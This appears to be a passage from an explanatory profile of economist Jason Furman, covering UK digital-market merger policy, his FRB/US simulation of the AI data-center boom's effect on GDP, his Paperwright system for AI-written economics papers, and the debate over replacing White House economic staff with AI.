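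An example with invented figures shows the difference. A large platform wants to buy a start-up that has a 30 percent chance of becoming a serious competitor. If the start-up became one, consumers would gain £1 billion. The merger would eliminate that chance but make the platform more efficient, saving consumers £50 million.

- **More likely than not:** The start-up would probably have failed anyway, so the CMA allows the merger.
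- **Balance of harms:** The expected loss is 30 percent of £1 billion, or £300 million. That is £250 million more than the benefit, so the CMA blocks the merger.

The panel's test makes more economic sense, since people routinely insure against large but unlikely losses. It also depends much more on guesswork. In the example, the CMA would block the merger even if the start-up had only a 6 percent chance of success, and nobody can reliably tell 6 percent from 3 percent for a young company. The panel said the harm had to be "credible and plausible," but that leaves a lot to the regulator's judgment.

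The most common objection to the panel's approach was that it could deter innovation. *Unlocking digital competition… but locking up innovation?*, a response to the review by the consultancy AlixPartners, raises this concern in its title. Many founders hope to sell their company to a bigger one, and their investors count on it. Uber told the panel that if regulators made such sales harder, start-ups might struggle to raise early funding, and some might never launch.

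The panel accepted that the prospect of a sale encourages people to start companies, but argued that it also influences what they build. If the best way to get rich is to sell to Google, it is safer to develop something that complements Google's products than something that could replace them. The panel did not propose a general presumption against digital mergers, and it limited the code of conduct to the most powerful companies so that smaller ones would not bear the cost. Both arguments about incentives were reasonable, but the panel had no estimate of which effect would be larger.

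### What the UK adopted

In its March 2020 Budget, the UK government accepted all six of the panel's strategic recommendations, including the digital markets unit and a tougher approach to mergers. The balance of harms test was instead among 20 more detailed proposals, and it did not become law.

The CMA opened a digital markets unit in April 2021, but it had no new powers until Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in 2024. The Act's digital markets rules took effect in January 2025 and allow the CMA to give a company strategic market status, set rules for its conduct, and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking them. The panel had wanted these companies to tell the CMA about every acquisition they planned. The Act requires them to report only some, generally those worth at least £25 million, and it keeps the "more likely than not" test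 for blocking a merger.

In October 2025, more than six and a half years after the panel called for faster action, the CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search, and then gave Apple and Google the same status for their mobile platforms. The search decision covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its results, and AI Mode, which lets people search through conversation. It does not cover Google's separate Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed rules that would require Google to rank search results fairly, much as the panel had suggested, and to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews.

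### Chatbots and the race with China

By 2026 Furman also saw a difference between chatbots and the older platforms. In *Who’ll win AI race?*, an interview for the Harvard Gazette (Sweet, 2026), he said Facebook's network effect was so strong that if one person used it, others had to as well. But one person can use ChatGPT while another uses Anthropic's Claude, and so far it has been fairly easy to switch. AI companies' valuations and spending look to him like bets on a winner-take-most market, but he considers it "far from certain" that they will get one. Furman has disclosed consulting for OpenAI, which may give him an interest in the question, though his doubts do not help justify the company's valuation.

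The success of ChatGPT and Claude also counts against the panel's 2019 forecast that AI would favor the companies that were already dominant. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the five companies that worried the panel. A lack of customer data turned out to be less of a barrier than the panel had expected, at least for building a chatbot.

Furman's argument about switching is strong for now, but his earlier work gives two reasons for caution. Search engines were also easy to leave until they began learning from their users, and a chatbot that remembers years of a user's conversations could become hard to leave too. The panel also found that high fixed costs can concentrate a market. If only a few companies can afford to train the best models, customers may have few choices even if they can switch freely.

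The advantage of having the best AI model depends on how many people need it. Furman compared frontier models, the most capable at a given time, to cars whose top speed keeps rising from 300 to 400 to 500 miles an hour. A racing driver cares about the difference, but most people would be fine at 100. He expects the best models to matter for cybersecurity and some advanced research, while everyone else can increasingly manage with much weaker ones. If he is right, the leading companies may be spending enormous sums to compete for a shrinking part of the market.

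He applied similar reasoning to the United States and China, which he regards as the only two major players. He thinks the race between them has no finish line and so cannot be won, and he expects each country to learn from and copy the other's discoveries. In his view, being ahead still matters for military and intelligence purposes, where the second-best system "just may not work." It also affects who gets rich, because the owners of the leading companies hold shares worth millions or billions of dollars.

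In a May 2025 video interview listed by Harvard Kennedy School (2025), Furman discussed how to balance regulation with innovation and argued that corporate social responsibility should not replace government action.

Furman's view of the most serious AI risks may have changed more. In 2018 he and Seamans mentioned only in passing Elon Musk's warning that AI threatened human civilization, as an example of "more extreme views." According to the subheading of Sweet's interview, Furman thinks the risk of AI systems going rogue will be a shared problem, whichever country is ahead.

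## Using AI to do economists' work, and the dispute that followed

In 2026 Furman began testing how much of an economist's work AI could already do, starting with his own. He then made a remark about his old office that annoyed many of his friends.

### Econvitals

On October 23, 2026, Furman launched Econvitals, a free website of economic data and analysis. He built it in his spare time, mostly with Claude. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, did some cross-checking, and research assistants helped a little. In the Axios article *AI economic research is getting really good*, Irwin (2026) found no single part of the site especially new but was struck by its low cost, because this much analysis used to take thousands of hours of work and a seven-figure budget.

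One tool analyzes speeches by Federal Reserve officials to estimate how "hawkish" each one is, or how inclined to raise interest rates to control inflation, and how their views have changed. Banks and consulting firms have long done this for paying clients. The site also emails out briefings on new data and research. Furman says the full system has more than 500,000 lines of code, according to EconoTimes' *Jason Furman Says Econvitals System Has More Than 500,000 Lines of Code* (2026). That count indicates the system's size but not its accuracy.

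### What the simulator found about the AI boom

By early November Furman had added a simulator to the site that lets visitors estimate how a tax cut, an interest rate increase, an oil price spike or a fall in stock prices would affect the American economy. It runs on FRB/US, the model that the Federal Reserve's staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. The model has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and the Fed's economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data. The Fed publishes the code, and Furman used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to work with it.

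In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman used the model to ask how different the economy would be without the data center boom. Spending on data centers and the equipment inside them had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Because some of that spending would have happened anyway, Furman counted only the part above the 2015–2022 trend. That excess began to grow in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

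The result depends mostly on his next assumption, that 75 percent of this extra spending went to imports. He put the share at about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a server made abroad, the purchase adds to investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import, so GDP does not change. That left only a quarter of the 1.3 percent, or about 0.3 percent of GDP, as American production.

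The model then adds the indirect effects. Construction workers and suppliers spend their new income, which raises output further. But the economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above target, so in the simulation the Fed raises interest rates, which reduces other investment, such as housing. The final estimate was also about 0.3 percent, so the indirect effects seem to have roughly canceled out.

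Furman then added the effect of the boom in stock prices to the estimate. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out, and people who own shares tend to spend more when their shares go up. Including this "wealth effect" doubled the estimated gain in GDP.

| Simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
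| Data centers only, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centers and stock prices, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centers only, end of 2028, if extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centers only, end of 2028, if it grows by another 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

In the model, an end to the data center boom and the loss of the gains in AI stocks would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. That would hurt, but it would be far from a recession. The estimate depends on the model being nearly symmetric, so that a bust does about as much harm as the boom did good, only faster. Real busts can be worse if they cause bankruptcies and make banks afraid to lend, and Furman himself left open whether the model's prediction was right.

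Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, who had helped write the rebuttal to Furman's Walmart paper, reached a similar view without the Fed's model. In *AI briefing*, he judged that rising stock prices had so far supported spending more than AI investment had, and that they were the more fragile of the two. He saw little evidence that the way companies were financing the boom would make a bust worse. In a rough calculation in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, he supposed that stock prices fell from 40 to 30 times companies' earnings. Households would then lose about $10 trillion in wealth and cut their spending by about 2 percent of that, or $200 billion, roughly 0.65 percent of GDP. In *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn called the simulation a "must read" for people who want to follow the boom's effects through the whole economy.

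Furman warns that his figures come from "just one model." The import share matters most, and he thinks the true share could be higher. If it were 90 percent, the American-made part of the extra spending would be only 0.13 percent of GDP. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which could eventually matter much more than the construction. Furman thinks these gains are beginning to appear but are still small and debatable.

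### The 92 percent figure

An effect of 0.3 percent looks small beside Furman's best-known statistic about the boom. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. That statistic does not by itself show that the economy would have stopped growing without AI.

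The two percentages are compatible. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 and grows by $10. If investment in computing rises from $40 to $49.20, it accounts for $9.20 of the $10, or 92 percent. A small category can account for most of the growth whenever it grows quickly and the rest of the economy hardly grows at all. If the economy had instead grown by $20, the same increase in computing would have accounted for only 46 percent, so the figure partly reflects how weak growth was elsewhere.

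It also doesn't account for where the equipment came from. If 75 percent of the extra $9.20 was spent on imports, only $2.30 was American production, which is 23 percent of the growth. The actual share for 2025 is probably higher, because Furman's calculation included software, much of which American companies write, and his later import estimate did not.

The 92 percent figure also doesn't show what would have happened without the boom. Furman said so at the time, and expected that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Later data fit that account, although they don't prove it. Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen to 16.1 percent of GDP from 16.8 percent in 2023–24, and that spending on factory construction fell 22 percent in a year. Expensive borrowing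 may explain some of this, but factory construction can fall for many other reasons.

The simulation is the better guide to how much the boom mattered, because it is an attempt to compare the economy with one that had no boom. Furman's 2025 number was correct as accounting, but many people wanted to use it to measure the boom's effect.

### Paperwright

Furman's most ambitious experiment is a system that writes economics papers. Furman, in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, says he built it in August 2026 to find out how far AI could get with almost no human help. He calls it Paperwright, and it works in this order:

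1. A person types a topic, often in a single line, and does nothing more.
2. Claude looks for a question worth asking within the topic and reads the existing research.
3. It gathers data and writes a plan for the analysis. The system time-stamps the plan before there are any results, which makes it harder to pick a method afterward because it gives a striking answer.
4. Claude runs the analysis and writes the paper.
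5. Simulated referees review the paper, as a journal's human referees would.
6. The system checks every number, quotation and citation against its source, and it does not release a paper containing a number it cannot trace.
7. It delivers the paper with the code behind it and a record of where the data came from.

On the morning of November 18, 2026, Furman typed one sentence asking an AI how the UK's minimum wage increase had affected jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later he had a 90-page paper. While it was being produced, he "taught a class and had lunch," he said in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch* (2026), a Technology Policy Institute podcast. The host, Scott Wallsten, estimated that a year earlier such a paper would have taken a trained economist and at least one assistant several months.

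Furman has posted five other papers, some of which began with prompts much longer than a sentence. The prompt for one, on whether data centers raise electricity prices, runs to about 200 words. It specifies the data to use, two statistical methods, an older method to compare them with, and a theoretical model with "at least three propositions." Writing that prompt took some of the hardest work in the project. The paper is good evidence that Claude can carry out a detailed research design, but weaker evidence that it can come up with one.

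For that paper, Claude used air pollution permits to work out when 182 American counties got their first data center. It then compared their electricity prices with those in counties that did not yet have one. Household prices fell by an estimated 0.4 percent over the next six years, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the more cautious estimates rule out only a fall of more than about 5 percent or a rise of more than about 4.5 percent, so an increase of nearly $7 on a monthly bill of $150 is still possible. After two rounds of review, the simulated referees still objected, among other things, that the paper lacked data on how much electricity each data center used, which public records do not provide.

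Another paper, 73 pages long, examines who buys additional US government debt and what it costs the government in interest. The plan included a test of how markets react when the Treasury announces unexpected borrowing. The test failed because the Treasury signals its plans in advance, leaving almost no surprise to measure. Claude reported the failure in full, whereas a human author hoping to publish might be tempted to drop the test.

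Furman told Irwin that AI, "if done properly," is factually more reliable than any human, and that its output is "completely reliable" if other AI agents check the facts. He blamed the idea that AI makes things up on outdated or incompetent use. Yet he warns readers of the five papers that nobody has verified them and that they "may contain mistakes."

These statements conflict less if "reliable" means only that each number matches its source. Paperwright can check that fairly well, but a paper's conclusion can be wrong even when every number is accurate, for instance because the counties that attract data centers differ from the others in a way the analysis missed. The simulated referees should catch such errors, but if they run on the same model as the author, they may miss the same ones. "Completely reliable" is too strong even for the facts, since the checking agents can also make mistakes.

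Furman says AI is better at routine analysis than at groundbreaking ideas and is not as creative as the best humans, though what counts as routine expands with each new model. Irwin thought the papers would not get a young economist tenure but were "remarkably competent" for so little human effort. That is an experienced journalist's opinion of their general quality, and it doesn't show whether the estimates are right.

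If the papers are competent, there may soon be a great many. Furman said that "any idiot" could now write 300 papers a year, and hoped economists would write better papers instead of more. Wallsten worried about Congress and government agencies, which rely on studies. If each side in a debate can produce a plausible study overnight, Congress and the agencies will need some way to decide which ones to believe. Researchers can help by posting their code, though someone still has to read it.

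### The remark about 20 staff

In the same Axios article, Furman said that if he were now running the CEA, the White House's small team of economic advisers, and had to choose between AI and 20 staff members who had PhDs or were working toward them, he "would somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems." He said he would still need people to handle meetings, reporters and Congress, but that these had been only a fraction of the work.

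Several economists objected within days, and Irwin (2026) collected their replies in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who had defended Furman during the Walmart dispute and later chaired the CEA under President Biden, said its work was "highly bespoke." Officials want to know how markets will react to a new inflation report, but they care more about how it fits the president's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa. In his view, "reading-the-room" matters most inside a White House, and AI is bad at it and probably always will be. This is a good argument for keeping experienced people close to the president, but a weaker one for keeping junior economists who write the first drafts of memos and seldom attend the meetings where they are discussed.

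Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who had worked for Furman at the CEA, asked where future leaders would come from. His staff had gone on to found the Yale Budget Lab, run economic policy at the Treasury and serve in later administrations. "That's what '20 staff' become," she wrote. Other institutions got most of the benefit of the experience these staff gained at the CEA. A CEA chair who replaced junior staff with AI might get the same memos for less money, but the Treasury and the Fed might find fewer experienced people to hire ten years later.

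Sahm developed a second objection in a Bloomberg Opinion column, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarized in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). She argued that Furman had put the CEA's tasks ahead of its mission, and that the most important part of that mission is stopping bad ideas. Her example was Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, who as a CEA staff economist in the 1960s wrote a memo against a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. The chair and the other two members are political appointees, chosen partly because they agree with the president. Many staff economists are on loan from universities or the Fed, so they have less to lose by saying no. In her experience, they objected more often, and the newest staff were often the best at noticing that something was wrong.

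Her claim that AI models often fail to point out bad ideas may not remain true, and a chair who wants criticism of a plan can always ask a model for it. But an economist with a university job to return to can object without being asked, and is harder to ignore than a model's written response.

Sahm also described a CEA project that began with a magazine article whose author was among the nearly half of Americans who could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. The president wanted to know why that was still true seven years into a recovery. The staff searched every dataset they could find and wrote several memos. She wrote that AI would have sped this up but could not have given a better answer, because nobody had one. That doesn't quite follow, since the purpose of research is to find answers nobody has yet, and Paperwright attempts to do that. Her stronger point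 is that she kept thinking about the question and later ran the Fed survey that had produced the figure.

Other economists disagreed about whether AI would reduce the number of jobs. Casey Mulligan, who served on President Trump's first-term CEA, had built AI tools at two federal offices. He found that they "needed more economists rather than fewer," because demand for research grew once it was better and faster. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. If AI halves the hours a memo takes and officials ask for three times as many memos, total hours rise by half. Mulligan's evidence comes from two offices that he worked with himself. Whether it applies to the CEA depends on how many more memos one president can use.

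Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, found it "very, very empowering" that a senior person with an idea no longer has to depend on anyone. But she also imagined a future, which she called science fiction speculation, in which too few young experts replace the old ones and AI starts to supply the ideas. She thought current policy needed to address that danger. Neale Mahoney of Stanford said older economists were responsible for building organizations where people and AI complement each other.

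### Furman's reply

On November 1 Furman answered in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He was annoyed with himself for choosing an example so provocative that it ended the conversation he wanted to start, but he did not withdraw the claim. When he ran the CEA it had about 35 people, including about ten senior economists and about ten junior staff. He now thought about ten people with AI could do most of what all 35 had done, so his remark about 20 "may have understated the case."

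His main evidence was his first job there, under Stiglitz and then Yellen. He tracked economic data, wrote short analyses and memos, drafted reports, worked on the administration's forecast and helped with speeches. He believes AI could "easily do 95 percent" of this with senior people directing it. The other 5 percent was accompanying Stiglitz on trips, and once included finding him a new tie after he spilled something on his.

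Some critics had suggested that AI could replace the chair more easily than the staff. Furman disagreed. As in his comparison with the National Economic Council, his reason was the mix of tasks in each job, not talent or rank. A chair mostly attends meetings, briefs the president, testifies to Congress and talks to other economists. Junior staff, and even some senior economists with decades of experience, spend most of their time on work that AI could do.

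This answers much of Bernstein's objection, because Furman would keep people for work that depends on personal contact. It partly answers Sahm's point about bad ideas, since Furman expects the remaining staff to talk constantly with economists inside and outside the government who would challenge them. But a team of ten would have fewer independent views than one of 35, and probably fewer newcomers. It also doesn't answer Mulligan's point, because Furman's estimate concerns what the CEA used to produce, while Mulligan was describing offices that began to produce more. Furman accepts the distinction and says the more important questions are what the CEA should do in future and whether AI should replace people, not just whether it could.

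The objection about training is the hardest for Furman to answer, and his own career supports Sahm. He says he would not be the person he is today without that first job and the guidance of Stiglitz and Yellen. Even so, 凤凰网 reports that he cannot defend keeping jobs in which AI could do most of the work. He advises students interested in economic policy to find something "distinctive and unique" to offer, because repackaging data no longer sets anyone apart. That is sensible advice, but many people discover what they have to offer by doing routine work alongside someone better at it.

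Sahm agrees with him that paying junior economists to watch over machines all day would waste public money and their talent. She would redesign their jobs so that they use AI to save time and check for errors, and spend more of their day on questions without ready answers. The CEA could try this fairly cheaply with its ten or so junior posts, but it would have to justify some of the cost as training, and most of the benefit would go to the economists' next employers.
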